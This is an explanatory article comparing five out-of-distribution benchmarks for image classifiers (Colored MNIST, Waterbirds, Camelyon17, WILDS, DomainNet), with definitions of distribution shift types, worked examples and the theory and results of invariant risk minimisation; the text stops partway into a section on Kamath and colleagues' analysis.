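# Out-of-distribution generalisation benchmarks compared: Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, Camelyon17, WILDS and DomainNet

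## Testing a model on data unlike its training data

A benchmark for out-of-distribution generalisation is a dataset, or a collection of datasets, for measuring how well a machine-learning model works when the test data differ systematically from the training data. Many of these benchmarks are for image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Five benchmarks appear often in research papers. In Colored MNIST, the relationship between a handwritten digit's colour and its label changes between training and testing. Waterbirds shows birds against backgrounds where they rarely appear, and Camelyon17 includes tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. WILDS is a collection that includes text, molecules and program code as well as images. DomainNet shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles of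 picture.

Machine learning researchers ordinarily shuffle their examples before setting some aside for testing, so that the training and test sets contain the same mix. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives MNIST as an example. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them until the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. A score on the shuffled test set is a fair estimate of performance on more data of the same kind, but shuffling discards information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. The paper also describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do very well by looking at the landscape. A picture of a cow on a beach will expose this reliance on the landscape,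 but a shuffled test set will not, because it has the same bias as the training set.

### Domains and mixtures

Formally, each example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input, such as an image, and a label, such as "cow". A probability distribution $P$ over these pairs describes how often each combination occurs. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong the model $f$ is on one example. Nobody can observe $P$ directly, so the usual training method minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

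$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all the training examples and ignores where they came from. Its justification rests on the assumption that the test examples will follow the same distribution as the training examples. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out that this assumption is untestable.

To describe what happens when it fails, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, divide the data into domains. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, for instance one hospital, one camera or one drawing style; the literature on invariance calls the same thing an environment. With $P_d$ for the distribution of domain $d$, the training and test data are two mixtures over one list of domains:

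$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$. In this notation, the distribution within each domain stays fixed, and only the weights differ between training and test. The learning algorithm receives the domain of each training example. Depending on the application, the model may also receive the domain at test time.

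In domain generalisation, a model is tested on domains that contributed no data to its training. For example, a tumour detector might be trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. The usual aim is a low average error on the new domain. This is possible only if the new domain shares some structure with the training domains, which the definition does not guarantee. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that each algorithm assumes a different kind of shared structure. In domain adaptation, a related problem, the algorithm also receives unlabelled examples from the test domain before making predictions there.

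In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. On the WILDS task of recognising land use in satellite images, Koh and colleagues report a model with 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. On a test set containing only these two regions, the model would score about 53% if nine in ten images came from the Americas, and about 35% if nine in ten came from Africa. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on each region, so it can't fall below the accuracy on the worst region, whatever the proportions. Researchers studying subpopulation shift therefore usually report accuracy on the worst subpopulation instead of the average.

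The parts of the mixture can also be groups, each defined by a label and some other attribute, such as "waterbird on land". Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use such groups in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

Some problems combine both set-ups. The satellite task has training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, so the test years are new to the model, but the same world regions appear in both sets.

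### What the gap in accuracy measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the shifted test distribution, and in-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on fresh examples from the training distribution. Koh and colleagues show that the difference between the two can be a misleading measure of the harm the shift does. One of their tasks is to find the heads of wheat plants in overhead photographs, with training fields in Europe and test fields in North America. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the crop grows densely. If the test fields were denser, even a model trained on North American data would score lower there, so part of the difference would come from the harder task rather than the shift.

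Koh and colleagues hold the test set fixed and vary the training data. Ideally, they would train a second model entirely on the test distribution, but there usually isn't enough labelled test data for that. Where they can, they instead mix some test-domain data into the training set and compare the two models on the same test examples. They do this for four of the ten WILDS datasets in their main results. For three others, they simply compare test performance with performance on held-out data from the training distribution. For two, they compare worst-case with average performance, and for the molecule dataset they randomly reshuffle all the data. The performance gaps that WILDS papers quote side by side therefore don't all measure the same quantity.

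Scores also depend on model selection, the rule for choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training does not adjust by itself) and for deciding when to stop. In ordinary machine learning one picks the settings that do best on a validation set from the same distribution as the test data. Under domain generalisation no such set is available without looking at the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules:

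- choose by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains;
- leave out each training domain in turn, and choose by average accuracy on the domain left out;
- choose by accuracy on the test domain itself, which they call an oracle and do not accept as a valid way to benchmark.

Across seven datasets, plain ERM averaged 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9% under these rules respectively, so the choice of rule alone changed the result by up to five points. WILDS instead uses a separate validation set from domains that appear in neither training nor test.

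### Training methods that recur

Nearly all of this work uses ERM as the baseline, often comparing it with the same three alternatives, which use domain or group labels.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, is designed to learn a representation of the input (the features a network computes from it) for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards groups with high loss during training. It needs group labels during training but not at test time. For domain generalisation, researchers treat each training domain as a group.

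CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features. It was designed for domain adaptation.

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight competitors, including these three, and none beat it by more than one percentage point on average under any of the selection rules. The comparison covered seven image datasets and used networks from that year, and they note that the result does not rule out better methods.

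### The five benchmarks

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They reduced MNIST to two labels (0 to 4 against 5 to 9) and coloured each grey digit red or green. Colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in the training data, but the correlation between colour and label is reversed in the test data.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test whether Group DRO could stop a model from relying on backgrounds. They combined bird photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset with scenes from the Places dataset, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird over land.

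Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa, who both worked on Waterbirds, later led the WILDS project. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to adapt ten existing datasets, on subjects from wildlife monitoring to code completion, to shifts that arise when people deploy models. They kept only datasets on which the shift substantially reduced performance and excluded others with real shifts but no appreciable drop, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often real shifts do harm. In version 2.0, the team added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets but didn't change the labelled data or the metrics, so older results remain comparable.

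Camelyon17 was originally a pathology challenge that used lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals. Its training and test sets both included slides from all five, so there was no shift in hospitals between them. Koh and colleagues cut the 50 slides with tumour annotations into small patches and put different hospitals in the training and test sets. Most papers on distribution shift that mention Camelyon17 mean this version, which is one of the ten WILDS datasets.

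Peng, Huang and colleagues collected DomainNet for *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) because existing domain adaptation datasets were small and methods had already reached about 90% accuracy on a popular one. They searched for images by combining an object name with a style, such as "aeroplane painting", and added drawings from the online game Quick, Draw! Domain generalisation researchers later adopted the dataset, and train models on five of its styles without any data from the sixth.

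Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and DomainNet are single datasets, while WILDS is a collection of datasets that includes Camelyon17. Averaging results over all five benchmarks would therefore count Camelyon17 twice.

| Benchmark | What changes | Real or constructed shift | Domains | Categories | Examples | Usual split | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Relation between colour and label | Constructed | 3 | 2 | Drawn from MNIST's 70,000 images | Two domains for training, one for test | Accuracy in the test domain |
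| Waterbirds | Proportions of bird and background combinations | Constructed | 2 backgrounds, hence 4 groups | 2 | 4,795 for training | The same four groups in training and test | Worst-group accuracy |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS version) | Hospital | Real | 5 | 2 | 455,954 | Three hospitals for training, one for validation, one for test | Average accuracy |
| WILDS (ten datasets) | Camera, hospital, laboratory batch, molecular structure, place, time, demographic group, user or code repository | Real | 5 to 120,084 | 2 to 1,139 in classification; other tasks predict boxes, code tokens or a number | 6,515 to 539,502 per dataset | New domains, changed proportions, or both | Differs by dataset |
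| DomainNet | Visual style | Real images, split by style | 6 | 345 | About 0.6 million | Five styles for training, one for test | Average accuracy |

The DomainNet total is approximate because Peng and colleagues give two figures. They list 569,010 images when comparing it with other datasets, but in the text they describe 423,500 images from web searches and 172,500 drawings, which add up to 596,000.

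Researchers disagree about the distinction in the column on real and constructed shifts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count DomainNet among the datasets whose domains arise from natural processes, since people do make sketches and paintings. Koh and colleagues are more sceptical of such splits. They cite PACS, a smaller dataset in which a model must generalise from cartoons to photographs, as a shift that is easy to characterise but unlikely to occur in deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz partly concede the point later in their paper, where they say that someone who needed to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few.

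Koh and colleagues acknowledge that constructed shifts have an advantage because the designer knows exactly what changed, so an experiment can isolate the effect of a background or a colour. But they doubt that robustness to one shift carries over to another, and they cite earlier work in which a method that improved results on a standard vision dataset consistently worsened them on real satellite images.

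The benchmarks also differ in whether a change of domain alters the relation between image and label. Of the seven datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, only Colored MNIST has this property. They think that in the other six, including DomainNet, the domain probably alters only which images occur.

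## Covariate, label, concept and semantic shift

When the domain changes, different inputs may turn up, some labels may become more common, or the same input may receive a different label. To separate these possibilities, one can split the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors, in either of two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label for a given input. $P(y)$ is how often each label occurs, and $P(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of the inputs that share a label. Between training and test,

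- in covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same (a covariate is an input variable);
- in label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same;
- in concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes;
- in semantic shift, the test data contain labels that never occurred in training.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define covariate, label and concept shift more narrowly, according to whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In credit card fraud, the cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ is the natural split and covariate shift can occur. In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so $P(y)P(x \mid y)$ is the natural split and label shift, which they call prior probability shift, can occur. They use "concept shift" only when $P(x)$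 stays fixed in problems like fraud, or $P(y)$ stays fixed in problems like diagnosis. They considered the problem impossible to solve at the time if both factors changed at once.

### A worked example

Suppose that objects are round or square, red or green, and labelled A or B. In training, 80% of round objects are labelled A and 80% of square objects are labelled B, whatever their colour. Most round objects are red and most square ones are green. The table gives invented counts for 100 training examples and for four test sets, with the number of objects labelled A first in each cell and the number labelled B second. The last two columns give the accuracy of a shape classifier, which answers A for round objects and B for square ones, and a colour classifier, which answers A for red objects and B for green ones.

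| Data | Round, red | Round, green | Square, red | Square, green | Shape classifier | Colour classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 32, 8 | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 8, 32 | 80% | 68% |
| Covariate shift | 8, 2 | 32, 8 | 8, 32 | 2, 8 | 80% | 32% |
| Label shift | 48, 4 | 12, 1 | 3, 4 | 12, 16 | 80% | 68% |
| Concept shift | 32, 8 | 2, 8 | 2, 8 | 8, 32 | 74% | 74% |
| Semantic shift | 32, 8 | 8, 2, plus 25 with label C | 2, 8 | 8, 32 | 64% | 54% |

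Under covariate shift, most round objects are green instead of red. A round green object still has an 80% chance of being an A, and the label probabilities for the other three combinations of shape and colour are also unchanged. Only the frequencies of the combinations have changed, but that is enough to make the colour classifier fail.

Under label shift, 75 objects have label A instead of 50. The mix of objects within each label stays the same; for example, 64% of the As are round and red in both sets. But $P(y \mid x)$ changes. A round object is now an A with probability 92%, up from 80%, and a square one with probability 43%, up from 20%. Because label shift usually changes $P(y \mid x)$, the broad definition of concept shift overlaps with label shift unless it excludes changes that the label frequencies explain. Both classifiers keep their scores here only because each has the same error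 rate on A and B.

In the concept shift row, the four combinations are as frequent as in training, but round green objects now usually have the label B. The shape classifier loses six points and the colour classifier gains six.

The last row adds 25 round green objects with a new label, C, to the original hundred. Any classifier that can answer only A or B gets all 25 wrong, however good its features are, so it would need some way to decline to answer. In terms of the factors, this is an extreme label shift, in which $P(\text{C})$ goes from zero to 20% while the objects within A and B stay the same.

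### Two meanings of covariate shift

The older meaning of "covariate shift" comes from statistics. Moreno-Torres and colleagues trace the term to Shimodaira, who used it in 2000 for a difference between the density of $x$ in the observed data and its density where predictions will be evaluated. He corrected for the difference by weighting each training example by the ratio of the second density to the first. In the worked example, round green objects would get a weight of 4, because they are four times as common in the test set as in the training set, and round red ones would get a weight of ¼. This correction works only if $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both sets, and several later authors include that condition in the definition of covariate shift.

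Covariate shift has not always been defined with $P(y \mid x)$ fixed. In a 2012 review, Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions from the literature and found one, by Cieslak and Chawla, in which covariate shift occurs when $P(y \mid x)$ differs. They also found a paper with two definitions that were not equivalent. Chawla co-wrote the review, as did Alaiz-Rodríguez, who had earlier published the definition with $P(y \mid x)$ fixed.

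The review even mislabels its own illustration as covariate shift, although $P(y \mid x)$ changes in it. The illustration has two classes whose inputs cluster around −1.5 and 1.5, and it moves the second cluster to 0.5. The review says this also moves the best boundary between the classes. When all errors count equally, the best prediction for an input depends only on $P(y \mid x)$, so the boundary can move only if $P(y \mid x)$ changes.

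The newer meaning comes from research on OOD detection, where the task is to recognise inputs that a classifier should refuse to classify. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives an early statement of it, using images from DomainNet as examples. If the training data are photographs of certain categories, sketches of the same categories show what the paper calls non-semantic shift, while photographs of other categories show semantic shift. Formally, under semantic shift the training and test data share no labels.

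Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "covariate shift" to mean non-semantic shift. They define it as a change in $P(x)$, such as a new domain, a change of style, or adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model). Their definition requires the set of classes to stay fixed, but not $P(y \mid x)$. They call the appearance of new classes "semantic (label) shift", which is easily confused with label shift in the statistical sense, where the classes are the same and only their frequencies change. They describe domain generalisation as involving covariate shift without semantic shift.

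The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) also means different things in OOD detection and domain generalisation. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for OOD detection, counts a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution if "dog" was a training category. In domain generalisation, a test set of blurred photographs would be out-of-distribution if the training photographs were sharp.

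Recent surveys follow both usages. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of distribution shift in general, defines covariate shift in the statistical way, but it defines semantic shift through the relation between input and target, which is close to concept shift. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) follows the OOD-detection usage. Its covariates include image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group, which can change without changing the class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a research paper, combines the two usages. It holds $P(y \mid x)$ fixed under covariate shift and defines semantic shift as the appearance of new classes.

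These differences matter for benchmarks like Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, because some of the definitions miss the covariate shift in the worked example. According to the medical survey, an image has shifted if at least one of its covariates has a value found in no training sample. But red and green both occur in training, so no object qualifies. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, and compares the overall frequencies of the categories on one and of the other features on the other. In the example, half the objects have label A and half are red in both training and test, so neither frequency changes. The relationship between label and colour does change, which some researchers call correlation shift. They distinguish it from diversity shift, where a feature occurs only in training or only in test.

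### When the image fixes the label

Suppose that $x$ is the whole image and that every photograph shows enough of the bird to tell whether it is a waterbird. Then $P(y \mid x)$ is 1 for one label and 0 for the other in every domain. Moving waterbirds onto land backgrounds is therefore covariate shift.

For a classifier that looks only at the background $b$, what matters is an average over all images with that background:

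$$P(y \mid b) = \sum_{x} P(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid b)$$

Only the second factor under the sum can change. When a larger share of the pictures with water show landbirds, water becomes a weaker sign of a waterbird, so the same change is concept shift if the input is the background alone. In the worked example, the covariate shift lowers the probability that a red object is an A from 68% to 32%, while the probability that a round red object is an A stays at 80%. The kind of shift a dataset contains therefore depends on which features of the input are considered.

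*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explicitly assumes that an image depends on semantic content and covariate content, and that its label depends on the semantic content alone. If that is true, and the semantic content is visible in the image, a change in the covariate content can't change $P(y \mid x)$. A change of appearance is then covariate shift in both senses. What counts as semantic depends on the list of labels. The paper points out that ImageNet-21K, a large collection of photographs, has categories for "beach" and "snow", which might be backgrounds in another dataset.

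The argument fails if some labels are wrong or debatable. The image then no longer determines the label, and an irrelevant feature such as colour may help predict which label the example received.

### Three versions of Colored MNIST

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces versions of Colored MNIST in which the same pictures can appear under different kinds of shift. All keep the original's two labels, "0 to 4" and "5 to 9", and three domains.

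In the covariate-shift version, the labels are correct. Ahuja and colleagues coloured the digits at random, then kept or discarded each picture with a probability that depended on whether its colour matched its label. As a result, 90% of the high digits are green in one training domain and 80% in the other, but 10% are green in the test domain.

The anti-causal version is the original Colored MNIST. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, and the colour then follows the flipped label, with the same three percentages. This version is called anti-causal because the label causes part of the picture.

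In the confounded version, a quarter of the labels are again flipped, but the colour depends on whether a flip occurred. The flip is a confounder because it influences both label and colour. If low and high digits are equally common, colour alone gives no information about the label. Combined with the digit, it helps indicate whether the digit's usual label applies.

Take a picture of a red 7. The table gives the probability that its label is "5 to 9", assuming that people never disagree about which digit they see:

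| Version | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anti-causal | 25% | 43% | 96% |
| Confounded | 96% | 92% | 25% |

The anti-causal row follows from Bayes' rule. Let $\beta$ be the share of examples whose colour disagrees with their label, which is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in the three domains. A 7 keeps its label with probability 0.75 and is then red with probability $\beta$. It receives the wrong label with probability 0.25 and is then red with probability $1-\beta$. Hence

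$$P(\text{5 to 9} \mid \text{red 7}) = \frac{0.75\beta}{0.75\beta + 0.25(1-\beta)} = \frac{3\beta}{1+2\beta}$$

In the covariate-shift version, the 100% depends on there being no doubt at all about the label. Ahuja and colleagues give a formula for the case where annotators assign the label "5 to 9" to the digit only with probability $p$. With $\psi$ for the probability of keeping a picture whose colour and label disagree (again 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9), the result for a red 7 is

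$$\frac{p\psi}{p\psi + (1-p)(1-\psi)}$$

They say that this is relatively stable across domains when $p$ is high, but $p$ has to be very high. At $p = 0.99$ the formula gives 92%, 96% and 99.9% in the three domains, but at $p = 0.95$ it gives 68%, 83% and 99%. Even slight disagreement between annotators can therefore turn covariate shift into concept shift for pictures with an unusual colour.

Ahuja and colleagues compared ERM with IRM on all three versions and on a hybrid, in which the colour follows the anti-causal rule for 80% of examples and the confounded rule for the rest. They used the same small network for both methods and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the error rate in the test domain, in percent.

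| Version | ERM, 1,000 examples | IRM, 1,000 examples | ERM, 60,000 examples | IRM, 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47.3 | 42.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Anti-causal | 78.0 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 32.8 |
| Confounded | 65.2 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| Hybrid | 65.4 | 67.0 | 59.7 | 32.8 |

On the covariate-shift version, neither method was clearly better, and which one performed better changed as the training set grew. With 1,000 examples, ERM misclassified nearly half the test images, even though $P(y \mid x)$ was the same in every domain. Covariate shift can do a lot of harm when data are scarce, because a model may rely on colour before it has learned to recognise the digits, but more data from the same domains largely solved the problem.

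On the anti-causal and confounded versions, more data hardly helped ERM, which did worse than guessing because the colour relation it had learned no longer held in the test domain. IRM did better than ERM from 10,000 examples onwards. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so even a model that identified every digit correctly would have a 25% error rate. IRM came fairly close to that on the anti-causal version but was only slightly better than chance on the confounded one. The comparison is imperfect because the methods trained for different lengths of time, ERM for 100 passes through the data and IRM for 1,000 gradient steps.

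The paper also gives a theoretical reason for this pattern. Under covariate shift, both methods approach the same solution, the expected label given the whole input, and need similar amounts of data. With confounded or anti-causal features, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data, while IRM can come close to the invariant solution. Ahuja and colleagues prove the IRM result only for linear and polynomial models, not for deep networks in general.

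The proof for covariate shift also assumes that every domain covers the same range of inputs. Photographs and sketches hardly overlap, so a model trained only on photographs has no such guarantee on sketches, even if $P(y \mid x)$ is fixed, because it has no sketches to learn from. A supplement to the paper, written as a conversation between two students, gives two explanations for why IRM did not beat ERM in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. One is this lack of overlap. The other is that $P(y \mid x)$ hardly varies between domains in most of those datasets, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also thought, because people labelled the images by looking at them.

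### The five benchmarks under both usages

The table below applies both usages to the five benchmarks. The entries for Colored MNIST refer to the original version, since other datasets share the name. For example, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the digit's shape fully determines the label and 2.5% of training images have a colour that conflicts with the label. The change in that dataset is covariate shift when the whole image is treated as the input.

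The statistical classification of Camelyon17 and DomainNet depends on the assumption that people label images the same way across hospitals or styles. This assumption is less plausible for the WILDS task of predicting a review's star rating, because two customers could write the same words and give different ratings.

All five benchmarks normally use a fixed list of categories, except for the WILDS tasks that don't predict categories. They therefore don't normally test semantic shift, although Hsu and colleagues used DomainNet to test it by holding back some of its categories.

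| Benchmark | Statistical usage: whole image | Statistical usage: changed feature alone | Usage in OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (original) | Concept shift, because of the label noise | Concept shift for colour | Covariate shift |
| Waterbirds | Covariate shift, if the bird settles the label | Concept shift for background | Covariate shift |
| Camelyon17 | Approximately covariate shift | No training value to compare if the new hospital's slides look different from all the others | Covariate shift |
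| WILDS | Mixed: covariate shift, label shift and, for ratings by different users, possibly concept shift | Differs by dataset | Covariate shift in the classification tasks |
| DomainNet | Approximately covariate shift, with little overlap between styles | No training value to compare, because the test style is new | Covariate shift |

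## Colour: Colored MNIST and the definition of an invariant feature

In the original Colored MNIST, a digit's shape has the same relation to the label in every domain, but the relation between its colour and the label changes. Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset to test whether a learning method can pick out the stable feature from the data alone. This required an exact definition of "stable", and much of the later work on invariance uses theirs.

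### Invariant predictors

They explain the idea with a regression problem in which $X_1$ influences $Y$, and $Y$ influences $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2) \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2) \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone by least squares gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains. Predicting it from $X_2$ alone gives 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. With both variables, nearly all the weight goes to $X_2$ (0.91 and 0.95), because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ more accurately in the training data. If something held $X_2$ at a million in a new domain, whatever the value of $Y$, any rule that puts weight on $X_2$ would fail, while the rule based on $X_1$ would work as before.

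The general definition splits a predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ computes features from the input, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Write $R_d(f)$ for the average loss of predictor $f$ in domain $d$. The representation elicits an invariant predictor over a set of domains if a single classifier $w$ minimises $R_d(w \circ \Phi)$ in all of those domains at once. For the squared error and the cross-entropy, two common losses, this amounts to requiring that

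$$\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h] = \mathbb{E}_{d'}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$$

for any two domains $d$ and $d'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. With two classes coded 0 and 1, the expectation is simply the probability of class 1. A feature is therefore invariant if each of its values goes with the same label probabilities in every domain considered.

Invariance depends on which domains are considered, so a feature that is invariant over two hospitals may not be over three. It also doesn't imply that the feature is useful. A representation that maps every image to the same number is invariant whenever the classes are equally common in all domains. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss:

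$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{d} R_d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_d(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } d$$

This is hard to solve because each constraint is itself an optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a version that ordinary gradient methods can handle, called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{d} \Big( R_d(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R_d(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

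Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, and the classifier only multiplies its output by a number $w$, fixed at 1. The gradient measures how much the loss in domain $d$ would change if all the outputs were multiplied by slightly more or less than 1. If the gradient is zero in every domain, 1 is the best multiplier in all of them. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and at $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary ERM.

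### The link to causes

Arjovsky and colleagues use structural equation models to connect this definition to causes, which it does not mention. In such a model, each variable is a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and some random noise. Interventions create different domains by replacing some of these functions. A valid intervention must, among other things, leave the expected label given the label's parents unchanged. A predictor is invariant across all the domains that valid interventions can produce if and only if it predicts from the label's parents alone. In the regression example, an invariant predictor therefore uses only $X_1$.

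But a learner sees only a few of these domains, so a predictor that is invariant in training may not be invariant elsewhere. Invariance also doesn't establish whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model in which the label produces the invariant features, and observe that one could equally read it as the features producing the label.

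### How the dataset works

The original dataset is the anti-causal version described above, in which shape is a direct cause of the label and colour is an effect of it. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the low digits 0 and the high digits 1, flipped a quarter of these labels, and then assigned red to label 1 and green to label 0. They swapped the colour in 20% of cases in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain. The versions by Ahuja and colleagues pair green, rather than red, with the high digits.

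The swapping probabilities determine how accurately each feature can predict the label. A rule that predicts 1 for red and 0 for green is correct whenever colour and label agree, which gives 80% and 90% accuracy in the training domains but 10% in the test domain. With perfect digit recognition, a rule based on the digit is 75% accurate in every domain, because it is wrong only when the label was flipped.

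When shape and colour conflict, the prediction of a model given both can match only one of them. An example is a red 3, whose shape indicates label 0 and whose colour indicates label 1. The same calculation as for the red 7 above gives a probability of $(1-p)/(1+2p)$ that its label is 1, where $p$ is the probability of a swapped colour. The table lists the values for the red 3 and for a red 8, whose shape and colour both indicate label 1.

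| | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour disagrees with the label | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the colour rule | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the shape rule | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Probability of label 1 for a red 3 | 57% | 75% | 4% |
| Probability of label 1 for a red 8 | 92% | 96% | 25% |

In both training domains, label 1 is the better guess for a red 3, where colour and shape conflict. When the two features agree, they give the same prediction, so the most accurate rule for the training data is to use colour alone. The flipped labels are necessary because without them the shape rule would be perfectly accurate and colour could not improve on it.

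Giving more weight to the harder training domain doesn't help, because colour disagrees with the label in only 10% to 20% of cases in any mixture of the two domains, and so still predicts the label better than shape does. Group DRO, with domains as groups, minimises the loss on the worst training domain and therefore leads to the same rule as ERM. The label probabilities given the colour differ between the two domains, which is the only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable, and IRM is designed to use that difference.

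### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the two training domains and averaged the accuracy over ten runs:

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50% | 50% |
| Best invariant model (hypothetical) | 75% | 75% |

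The ERM network scored 17.1% on the test domain, far worse than guessing, as expected from the arithmetic. A model would score roughly the same if, when colour and shape indicated different labels, it followed colour nine times out of ten and shape the rest of the time.

The network's training accuracy was 87.4%. No rule can average more than 85% on fresh examples from the two training domains, so the network had memorised some of the individual training images. This fits a hypothesis from earlier work by Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, which he repeats in *Against All Likelihood* (2026). He proposes that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most training examples and then memorise the exceptions.

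IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test domain, where it was roughly six points below that of the network trained on grey images, which can't use colour. For each model, Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's output, separately for each domain. The curves for the three domains were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they still diverged at extreme outputs, which Arjovsky and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples there.

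According to the paper, IRM isn't the only method that could succeed on this dataset. Digit shapes and label frequencies are the same in all three domains, so a method that matches the distribution of features within each class across domains could in principle do equally well. Such a method would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains.

The 66.9% also depends heavily on how the model was selected. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random hyperparameters for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test domains, while they set the ERM hyperparameters arbitrarily. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reports that when IRM was selected on held-out data from the training domains instead, it scored 10.2% on the reversed domain, no better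 than the colour rule.

That paper also reports IRM's accuracy on each of the other two domains, with the reversed domain in the training set, as 72.5% and 73.3%. These tests are much easier because, when half the training data have reversed colours, colour and label agree in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples, so even ERM gains little by using colour. The average over the three tests, 52.0%, is therefore a poor measure of how well IRM works when colour strongly predicts the label in the training data.

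### When the penalty rewards the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the class that the digit indicates and one for its colour. Labels are coded as −1 and 1. Each bit equals the label unless it is flipped, and the two bits are flipped independently. A predictor is then a table of four numbers, so one can work out exactly which predictor each objective would yield with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

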